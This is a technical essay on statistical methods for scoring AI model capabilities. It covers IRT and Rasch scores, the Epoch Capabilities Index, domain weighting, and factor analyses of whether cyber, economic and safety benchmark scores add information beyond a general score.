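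p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The odds of success are e^(θ − δ), so a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds on every task by the same factor.

To fit the formula, CAISI starts with a table of which models solved which tasks, then searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that best match it. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests. If a third model took both sets, the fit can use its results to adjust for the difference in difficulty.

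CAISI then rescales the scores so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds, as in chess Elo ratings. For two models, the ratio of their odds on the same task is 10 raised to the power (difference in points ÷ 400). The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 800 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1260. Under the formula, this 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of success on any given task, because 10 to the power 460/400 is about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14, so GPT-5.5's chance of solving it is 14/15, or about 93%. The same calculation gives very different gains on easier and harder tasks.

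| V4 Pro's chance on a task | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |
| 99% | 99 | 1,398 | 99.9% |

The last row shows why saturated tests distort scores less here than in a plain average. The formula predicts that two models with very different abilities will both score close to 100% on easy tasks, so a near tie on those tasks is very little evidence that the models are equally capable.

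The factor of 14 applies to the odds of success on a single task, not to the odds implied by a whole benchmark's score. On CTF-Archive, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, an odds ratio of about 5. On FrontierScience they scored 74% and 79%, a ratio of 1.3. One reason is that benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro has a 1% chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 99% chance on the rest, and so scores 50%. GPT-5.5 would have chances of 12% and 99.9% and would score 56%, whereas applying the factor of 14 to the overall score would give 93%. The one-parameter formula might also fit some benchmarks badly, and the percentages alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

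CAISI gives both scores a 95% confidence interval of ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference is about 460 ± 40 points, which puts the ratio of the odds between 11 and 18. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 749 ± 46. Its difference from V4 Pro is 51 ± 54 points, so it isn't clear which of the two is better. None of these intervals includes the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

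The one-parameter formula is also closer to averaging than it looks. Statisticians call it the Rasch model, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, lists "the sufficiency of sum scores" among the reasons for its special status. This means that if every model attempts the same tasks and all the tasks have equal weight, the number of tasks a model solves determines its estimated ability. The fit changes the distances between models but ranks them in the same order as a simple count would, and IRT can't make up for badly chosen tests.

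### How much each domain counts

When CAISI fitted the scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro, it weighted five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally, so a domain doesn't count for more because it has more benchmarks. The next table shows how much difference this weighting can make, using plain averages of the nine results that CAISI published with the evaluation.

| Domain | Tests | Weight if tests count equally | Weight if domains count equally | GPT-5.5 (%) | V4 Pro (%) |
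|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 11% | 20% | 71.0 | 32.0 |
| Software engineering | 2 | 22% | 20% | 79.5 | 59.0 |
| Natural sciences | 2 | 22% | 20% | 87.5 | 82.0 |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 11% | 20% | 79.0 | 46.0 |
| Maths | 3 | 33% | 20% | 98.3 | 96.3 |

If each test counts equally, GPT-5.5 averages 86.6% and V4 Pro 72.1%, a gap of 14.4 points. If each domain counts equally, the averages are 83.1% and 63.1%, a gap of 20 points. The second gap is larger because equal domain weighting gives less weight to maths, where the models are nearly level, and more to cyber and abstract reasoning, where they are far apart. CAISI applied its weights inside the IRT fit and used 16 benchmarks, so these averages illustrate the effect of weighting but don't reproduce CAISI's scores.

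Equal weights are not neutral either, because they depend on where the boundaries between domains are drawn. Cyber and software engineering together have 40% of the weight in this scheme, but they would have 25% if CAISI had merged them into one "coding" domain. No grouping is obviously correct, since equal weights don't reflect how much harm a skill could do or how much it is worth to a business.

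The July assessment of GLM-5.2 leaves more to work out. CAISI fitted one set of scores for "overall capabilities" and a separate set for cyber, which might suggest that the overall score excludes cyber. But it says that it used 15 benchmarks for the overall fit, and the assessment's list of benchmarks reaches that number only if the cyber ones count:

- Cyber has four: ExploitBench, CTF-Archive, Cybench and CVE-Bench.
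- Software engineering has three: PortBench, SWE-bench Verified and Breakpoint.
- Science and knowledge has five: FrontierScience, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU.
- Maths has three: SMT, OTIS AIME and PUMaC.

The overall score almost certainly includes cyber, because there would be only 11 without it. The list contains six "historical" benchmarks that are used in the fit but missing from the main results table.

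CAISI doesn't give the weights for this fit. Cyber would have 25% of the total weight if the four domains counted equally and 27% if the 15 benchmarks did. If every question counted equally, cyber would have very little weight, because the largest benchmarks have far more questions. MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, has 12,257 questions according to the Stanford AIMS Lab, 43 times the number of tasks in CTF-Archive.

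Because the overall score includes the cyber tests, a model that improved only in cyber would rise on both the overall score and the cyber score. The overall score is therefore not an independent check on the cyber score. To find out whether a model is unusually strong in cyber for its general ability, a designer should also fit a general score that leaves out the cyber tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

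Epoch AI's general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is calculated from overall benchmark scores rather than results on single tasks. This suits an organisation that collects other people's results, because developers usually publish a percentage rather than a list of the tasks a model solved. The statistical model comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They fitted it to 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing.

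Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, describes how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. CAISI's one-parameter formula has no equivalent parameter. The steeper the slope, the narrower the range of capability over which models go from poor to excellent scores.

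Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning work, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| ECI | Expected WeirdML score (slope 0.08) | Expected ARC-AGI score (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

An ECI point therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in odds. A ten-point increase multiplies the expected odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, whereas a 400-point increase on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds by ten on every task. No simple rule converts between ECI and CAISI points.

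Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no error bars because Epoch AI set them by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. For reference, Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at roughly 8 points.

The current version of the index uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. A model's published ECI is the average of its capability range, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The calculation does not use release dates, developers or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the benchmark results.

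The fit sets the weights, giving more to benchmarks that are steep, consistent and close to the model's level. Epoch AI's formulas imply that the information in one score is roughly proportional to α²μ(1 − μ)/s², where α is the benchmark's steepness, μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise. At the same level of noise, an ARC-AGI score near 50% carries about seven times as much information about capability as a WeirdML score near 50%. If two benchmarks are equally steep and noisy, one with an expected score of 99% carries about a twenty-fifth as much information as one with an expected score of 50%.

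These weights are statistically sensible, but they depend on which benchmarks are included. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives a total of 41. If most of them tested mathematics, the "general" capability that best explained the results would lean towards mathematics. A benchmark whose results disagreed with the rest would look noisy and get less weight, even if it measured something important. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own domain.

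Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions still explained an average of 81% of the variation in the actual scores. But the errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Domain scores are one way to show such differences.

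### Mathematics, software and cyber versions

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how scores for mathematics and software engineering are calculated. The method keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index fixed and re-estimates each model's capability using only its results in the relevant domain. It doesn't add any tests. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in a domain to get a score, compared with at least four for the general index.

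A domain score based on only two benchmarks can have a narrow uncertainty interval even though a third might have given a very different result. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a random sample from the model's results in the domain, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score. If the two results happen to imply the same capability, every sample gives nearly the same score, and the only uncertainty left comes from the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes. Reports should therefore show the number of benchmarks beside each domain score.

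Cyber needs extra tests because the general index contains almost no cyber tests. Epoch AI adds 34 cyber benchmarks, fits them together with the general ones to find their difficulties and slopes, and then estimates capability from the cyber results. Some models have enough cyber results for a cyber score but too few other results for a general one. Since the published general index doesn't use the added tests, the two scores overlap much less than CAISI's overall and cyber scores do. Open-weight models also trail by more on the cyber version. Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months on the general index since January 2026, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on the cyber version.

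The domain scores can't show which domain is improving fastest, because Epoch AI rescales each of them to the same two anchors:

domain score = 130 + 20 × (C − C₁)/(C₂ − C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the raw capabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in that domain. If their raw values were 1 and 3 in mathematics and 1 and 2 in software, mathematics would have improved twice as fast, but both domain scores would rise by 20 points. If a later model then gained one more raw unit in each domain, its mathematics score would rise by 10 points and its software score by 20. Software would appear to be improving twice as fast even though the raw gains were equal.

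The anchors also affect comparisons between a single model's scores. GPT-5 scores 150 in every domain by definition, even if it is better at mathematics than at software. A model with a mathematics score above its general score is therefore stronger in mathematics, relative to its overall ability, than the anchor models are. The scores are still useful for spotting a sudden jump in one domain, or a family of models that goes from doing worse than expected in a domain to doing better than expected.

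### Choices to publish with a score

The designer of an evaluation should choose the benchmarks before seeing the results. In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI, which had committed to its suite in advance, found V4 Pro closer to the older GPT-5. Two of CAISI's benchmarks were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them. V4 Pro scored far below GPT-5.5 on both.

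The choice of tests can change which model is ahead. In CAISI's July table, GPT-5.5 scores 70.5% on CTF-Archive and Mythos Preview scores 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Mythos Preview leads clearly on ExploitBench, with 57.2% to GPT-5.5's 40.7%. A cyber score based only on CTF-Archive would therefore put GPT-5.5 ahead, while an average of the two tests would put Mythos Preview ahead.

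The name of a domain score can also suggest broader coverage than its tests provide. The first version of Epoch AI's cyber index, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen benchmarks. Most measured the ability to exploit known software flaws, and only one was explicitly about defence. Epoch AI therefore drew a firm conclusion about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws but a much weaker one about its ability to find them. A label such as "mainly exploit development" would describe this index more precisely than "cyber".

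Scoring rules need to be public too. The same index mixed benchmarks that allow one attempt with others that count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 20% with one attempt and 93% with 12. An IRT model can account for this by treating the multi-attempt benchmarks as easier, but only if every model gets the same number of attempts.

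Some benchmarks contain tasks that no model could solve. ExploitGym has 898 software flaws, and its designers estimated that only 60–70% of them can be exploited in the way the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum score, so a raw score of 32.5% became 50%. It checked that the results were not sensitive to the choice of ceiling at or above 50%, which is good practice when the ceiling is an estimate.

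A higher score doesn't always mean more of the ability a test covers. *BenchMIRT*, an analysis of 16 benchmarks by the research institute Ai2, includes WMDP, which covers dangerous biology, chemistry and cyber knowledge. In the version Ai2 analysed, a model scored well by refusing or failing to provide that knowledge. Another evaluator could reward correct answers instead. If a designer combined both versions in one biology score without reversing one of them, the results would partly cancel out.

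Publishing the weights lets readers check how much the result depends on them. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview is 13.9 points if every test counts equally, 15.6 if each of the four domains does, and 20.8 if the evaluator drops maths. Mythos Preview leads under all three weightings, but the size of its lead depends on which one is used. When the weights come from a statistical fit, as in the ECI, a designer can leave out one domain at a time and publish how much the scores change.

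**Missing results.** The designer should say which results are missing, why, and what replaced them. CAISI marks DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive as an estimate from a subset of the tasks. IRT can produce such estimates by inferring a model's ability from the tasks it attempted, then using the difficulty of each remaining task to estimate the model's chance of solving it. This works if the missing tasks need much the same skills as the attempted ones, but it is riskier when a whole kind of test is missing. CAISI and AISI could run only a selection of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how they had to host it, so its cyber score covers a narrower set of skills.

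The reason a score is missing matters because results rarely go missing at random. Developers may publish only the scores that flatter their models, so Epoch AI doesn't rely on their reports alone. Missing scores can also hide a model's strengths. Mythos Preview was the only model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But AISI didn't publish the model's average progress, so Epoch AI had to leave this result out of the cyber index.

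Epoch AI's general index also requires at least four of a model's scores to fall between 10% and 90%. This excludes models whose results are nearly all at the top or bottom of the scale, where scores are a poor measure of ability. As a result, an exceptionally strong new model could go without an index score until someone writes harder tests.

**Retiring saturated tests.** Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and cyber benchmarks can saturate much faster. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Saturation can hide real differences between models. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, and the gap became clear only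 with newer tests such as ExploitBench.

A designer can stop running a saturated test on new models but keep its old results. CAISI's historical benchmarks, for example, still help to place older models on the scale. If the designer deletes the old results too, scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to compare models over time, instead of the firm's main index, because the main index's tests change between versions.

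Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. These estimates change as more results arrive, so an older model's ECI can shift slightly even though nobody has tested it again. Reports should therefore give the version or date of the fit with each score, and all the scores in a chart should come from the same fit.

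Linking an old test to its replacement takes more shared models than evaluators usually have. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) fitted a straight line to six models' scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A slope of 1 would mean that the new test shifts every score by the same amount. The slope was 0.98 using the logarithm of the odds but 1.31 using raw percentages, so whether the shift looked uniform depended on the scale. With six models, he could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 shared models for this pair of tests, though fewer might be enough if they covered the full range of scores on the old test. An evaluator who plans to retire a test should therefore run both tests on strong and weak models while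 the old test still separates their scores.

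## Checking whether domain scores add information

Models with high general scores usually do well in individual domains too, so an evaluator who publishes both kinds of score should check whether the domain score adds information. If the general score predicts a domain's results poorly, either the domain's tests measure something the general score doesn't capture or their results are noisy.

Evaluators can use two tests to check whether domain scores add information. A structural test looks for a pattern that the domain's benchmarks share but the rest of the suite does not. A predictive test compares two forecasts of a model's result on a benchmark left out of the analysis, one based on a single general score and the other on a profile of several scores. The two tests can give opposite results for the same benchmarks.

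### Correlations, components and factors

Both tests start from correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 1 (perfectly together) through 0 (no consistent relationship) to −1 (in opposite directions). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the results of 4,395 open models on 19 language and reasoning tasks. Two tasks that involve looking up the attributes of listed items correlated at 0.93, so nearly the same models did well on both. A sports task and a logic puzzle called Web of Lies correlated at only 0.11.

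A principal component is a weighted sum of test scores. The first component uses the weights that spread the models out most, so it is the single number that keeps the most variation in the scores. The second component keeps the most of what is left, and so on. If an evaluator rescales p tests to have the same spread, and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is:

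(1 + (p − 1)r)/p

If each pair of twelve tests has a correlation of 0.79, the first principal component explains about 81% of the variance in standardized scores. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of describing a high average correlation.

A factor is a hidden ability that a statistician assumes lies behind several tests. With two factors, the model for each test is:

score = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + ε

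Here f₁ and f₂ are a model's abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the test's loadings, which describe how strongly it depends on each ability. The last term, ε, covers measurement error and anything peculiar to that test. Principal components have no such term, so they mix a test's peculiarities with the ability it shares with other tests. Some studies therefore report a component's share of the total variance, while others report a factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common, and the two percentages are not comparable.

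Random scores also produce components, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. In parallel analysis, they generate many sets of random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep only the components that are larger in the real data than in nearly all of the random sets.

### Two tests with opposite answers

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, ran both tests on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026 to see whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything beyond general test-taking ability. The study covered 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

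The structural test found no separate economic ability. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, close to what the formula above predicts from the benchmarks' average correlation of 0.79. With each benchmark contributing one unit of variance, the first component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units and the second for 0.91. Random data produced second components of up to 1.57, so parallel analysis kept only the first component.

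Zhu also set the number of factors to three, after removing the effect of release date. All four economic benchmarks then loaded mainly on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a difficult coding test loaded on it at 0.82 and a test of broad factual knowledge at 0.69, so "economic" would be a doubtful name for it.

For the predictive test, Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, once using their average and once using three factors. To avoid leaking the answers into the forecast, Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the models being predicted. The table shows how much the three-factor forecast reduced the mean squared error, with each benchmark's variance scaled to 1.

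| Benchmark left out | Type of work | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional tasks | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| τ³-Banking | Multi-step banking tasks | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
| τ²-Bench | Tasks that need tools | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
| All four | | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |

The improvement is small and depends on the forecasting method. With ridge regression, a linear method, the plain average explained 77.1% of the variance in the economic scores and three factors explained 80.8%. With two methods based on decision trees, the three-factor forecast was worse than the forecast from the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear result is more credible, because the tree methods fitted the data less well and 96 configurations may be too few for them, but its interval understates the uncertainty.

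Three factors also improved the forecasts for the other eight benchmarks, by an average of 0.048, so the extra information was not specific to economic work either. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. The result is a good reason to publish several scores instead of one, but it doesn't show that the economic benchmarks contain information that the other eight lack. To test that, an evaluator would have to leave out all four economic benchmarks at once, which the study did not do.

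The two tests give different results partly because they differ in sensitivity. With 96 configurations, a second component has to account for about 13% of the total variance to pass parallel analysis, while a predictive test can detect a much smaller effect. Zhu recommends running both and stating which one a benchmark passed.

### Subject scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas, and readers often treat its subject scores as measures of separate abilities. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tested whether they are, using 29 models and 428 text-only questions.

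If chemistry were a separate ability, the same models would tend to solve the same chemistry questions, and those questions would cluster together. The researchers found that subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the first three principal components. With so few models, some clustering appears by chance, so they also simulated tests that measured only one ability. In these simulations, the labels explained 3.1% on average. The observed 3.5% was below the 4.2% threshold for evidence of separate abilities.

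Finding no separate abilities means little if the method could not have detected them. Sharma and colleagues therefore simulated data with two or three separate abilities and counted how often their methods found them. The table shows results for two of the four methods. Where it gives two figures, one is for data with two abilities and the other is for data with three.

| True correlation between abilities | Detected from clusters of questions | Detected from changes in model rankings |
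|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (one ability) | 5% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 33–37% | 13–14% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 26–31% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 50–56% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80–97% |

The clustering result makes it unlikely that the subjects fall into groups whose abilities correlate at 0.8 or less, but it can't rule out groups whose abilities correlate at 0.9.

The second method, which compared how the models ranked in each pair of subjects, gave a different answer even though it is less sensitive. The median correlation between rankings was 0.43, whereas the single-ability simulations averaged 0.68 and fell that low only 0.6% of the time. A median of 0.43 is typical when abilities correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, but the clustering method would almost always have detected abilities that distinct. Neither one ability nor a simple split by subject fits both results. The models may differ in skills that cut across subjects, such as eliminating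 wrong answers, which the simulations did not include.

Some subject scores would be hard to use in any case. The set has only 22 chemistry questions, and average accuracy across all questions was 17%. At that accuracy, a chemistry score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

### What the general factor reflects

A strong general factor is a statistical pattern that can have several causes, including model size. In the data Kearns analysed, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared across tasks, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a proxy for size. In Kearns's statistical model that takes size into account, the two largest factors have shares of 41% and 36%, so no single factor dominates.

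The model also converted the percentages to something close to log odds. A version with this conversion but no information about size had almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the conversion seems to explain the change better than size does. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Evaluators should run the analysis on both scales before drawing conclusions from the first factor's share.

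The correlations themselves provide better evidence for the role of model size. When Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains part of the correlation, but models that do well for their size on one task still tend to do well on others.

Release date can have a similar effect. If mathematics and cyber ability were unrelated among models released in the same month, but both rose steadily over two years, they would correlate strongly in a sample that covered the whole period. Developers rarely publish the size of frontier models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true effect could be large or nil.

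Developers' priorities also affect how models score across domains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captured about half the variance. The second was only borderline statistically significant, but models that scored high on it were recognisably good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all Claude models, while the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

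Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but Epoch AI treats Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent one.

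Whether the relationship between general and domain scores depends on how models are trained matters more for risk domains than for most others. If it does, a developer could break the relationship by training a model heavily on cyber tasks or by deliberately leaving dangerous biology out of its training data. An evaluator who had relied on the relationship could not detect the change from the general score.

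### Weapons knowledge and other safety benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of analysis to safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They were concerned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a general score, using the first principal component of the models' results on twelve capability benchmarks. This component captured 70.8% of the variance. They then correlated the general score with each safety benchmark, after orienting the safety scores so that higher meant safer.

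| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
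| WMDP, chemistry | Lacks hazardous chemical knowledge | −0.81 |
| WMDP, cyber | Lacks hazardous cyber knowledge | −0.86 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked general capability. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model.

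The three weapons-knowledge tests have negative correlations only because models with less knowledge get higher scores. If the sign is reversed so that higher scores mean more capability, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.88.

The weapons tests correlated with general ability at least as strongly as another ordinary capability test would have. The twelve capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and a thirteenth test that correlated at 0.675 with each of them would have a correlation with their average of 12 × 0.675 ÷ √(12 + 132 × 0.675), or about 0.81.

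These results are evidence about knowledge in models from 2024. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether a model could carry out a long cyber operation or help a beginner fix a failed experiment. The sample also ran from a model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the larger open models at the time, and almost any two knowledge tests would correlate strongly across such a wide range.

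Later studies have confirmed the strong general factor but also found exceptions to it. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) reports that ability in most subjects is close to a general ability, while ability in a smaller group differs from it substantially. Combining all subjects into one score would hide those differences.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models a new suite based on psychological tests. The suite's average score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. With only ten models, the 95% interval for the puzzles' correlation is about −0.57 to 0.68, so they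 may track general ability better than the 0.09 suggests. Even so, a suite's correlation with general ability doesn't establish that every test in it correlates too.

### From many models to two

Most of these correlations cover dozens or thousands of models that vary widely in ability. A developer or government institute usually asks a narrower question, such as whether two leading models with the same general score are equally capable at cyber tasks. A high correlation across the whole range is weak evidence that they are.

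To see why, suppose that a model's domain ability is the sum of its general ability and an independent domain-specific part, and that both parts are normally distributed. Suppose also that the general scores of frontier models are spread only a quarter as widely as those of all models. The last column of the table gives the chance that two models with identical general scores differ in domain ability by more than half its standard deviation across all models.

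| Correlation across all models | Correlation among frontier models | Chance of a large domain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.61 | 26% |
| 0.90 | 0.46 | 42% |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 56% |

Some of these differences would be measurement noise, since no test is perfectly reliable. But even with a correlation as strong as 0.90, two models that are equally capable overall can differ considerably in one domain.

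Real models do depart from such forecasts. Although Zhu's best forecast of GDPval scores explained 88% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.94), one version of xAI's Grok 4.3 beat its forecast by 1.14 standard deviations.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares models within single periods. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models have become more specialised, and calls the results provisional. They are weak evidence because four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance, and usually much more, even if the scores were random. Some of the benchmarks were also close to saturation by the later period, which lowers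 correlations whether or not models are specialising.

Kearns checked this in more detail by fitting a method to the lowest 80% of scores on each of the 19 tasks and then predicting the top 20%. On 13 tasks, the squared error was lower for the top scorers than for the rest, but it rose from 0.5 to 4.8 on Web of Lies and from 1.7 to 5.9 on a task about the order of events. A profile based on weaker models can therefore predict the strongest ones well on most tests and fail badly on a few. The method's average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an older method based on principal components, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

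The tests may also be least precise for the strongest models. Sharma and colleagues found that their questions from Humanity's Last Exam best separated models of middling ability, and that precision fell sharply at the level of the top two or three. If two leading models have similar subject scores on these questions, the test may be too imprecise to tell them apart.

### Evidence from risk-domain tests

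Few of these studies included tests from a risk domain. None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks covers cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the tasks Kearns used are unrelated to either domain. Humanity's Last Exam has questions on biology and medicine, but it was not designed to measure help with weapons. The WMDP results from 2024 are the most direct evidence on biology, but they measure only knowledge.

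There is a little more evidence for cyber. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, covers science, mathematics, coding and cyber. They tested whether the transcripts from a saturated test, the full records of how models solved each task, still contain useful information. They collected tasks that the three best earlier models had all solved, kept only the correct solutions, and tried to use them to predict how newer models would do on harder tasks.

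The best method used a language model to judge which of two transcripts showed more ability. Across 16 newer models, its squared error was about a fifth that of a baseline that assigned every model the earlier models' average ability. Two models with perfect scores on the same tasks can therefore still differ measurably in ability.

Cyber and coding transcripts contained information about the models' ability in different places. Hiding the models' use of tools raised the prediction error for cyber from 0.20 to 0.79 but made no difference for coding. Coding and cyber transcripts also helped to predict ability in mathematics and science, but not the reverse. If this is right, a general score based mainly on mathematics and science tests is a poor guide to cyber ability. But the cyber results come from only two benchmarks, and the researchers estimated ability separately in each domain, so they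 did not test directly for a cyber factor.

In the same study, judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. Any forecast based on past models could fail in the same way after training methods change.

Open-weight models trail the frontier by more on Epoch AI's cyber index than on its general one. This difference would be unlikely if the two indexes measured the same thing equally well, so it is indirect evidence for the same conclusion as the cross-domain results.

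### A procedure for an evaluator's own suite

Evaluators can test whether domain scores add information on their own benchmarks. The following procedure combines Zhu's two tests with Sharma and colleagues' simulations and adapts them to a risk domain such as cyber.

1. Before looking at the results, list the domain's tests and define a general score that leaves them out. Include general tests in the same format, such as long agent tasks that have nothing to do with cyber. Otherwise the domain tests may appear to share a special ability when they only share a format.
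2. Collect results for as many models as possible, with one row for each model and the same elicitation throughout. Record release dates. Leave missing scores blank, because filling the gaps from similar models can hide real differences.
3. Prepare the scores both as percentages and as log odds, and with and without an adjustment for release date. Run the remaining steps on every version.
4. For the structural test, use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, then check whether the domain's tests load together on a factor of their own.
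5. For the predictive test, leave out one domain test. Predict its scores first from the general score alone, then from the general score plus the other domain tests. Repeat this for each domain test and average the reduction in error.
6. Simulate suites of the same size in which there is only one ability, then suites in which domain ability correlates with general ability at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Count how often each test detects the difference.
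7. For each recent frontier model, calculate the gap between its actual domain score and the score that the general score predicts.

Step 5 checks directly whether the domain's tests share information that the general score lacks, whereas Zhu's predictive test compared two ways of summarising the other benchmarks. Step 5 needs at least two domain tests and works better with more. The evaluator should always predict scores for models that the calculation has not used, and should keep closely related models, such as the large and small versions of one model, on the same side of the split. Resampling the models many times gives an interval for the reduction in error.

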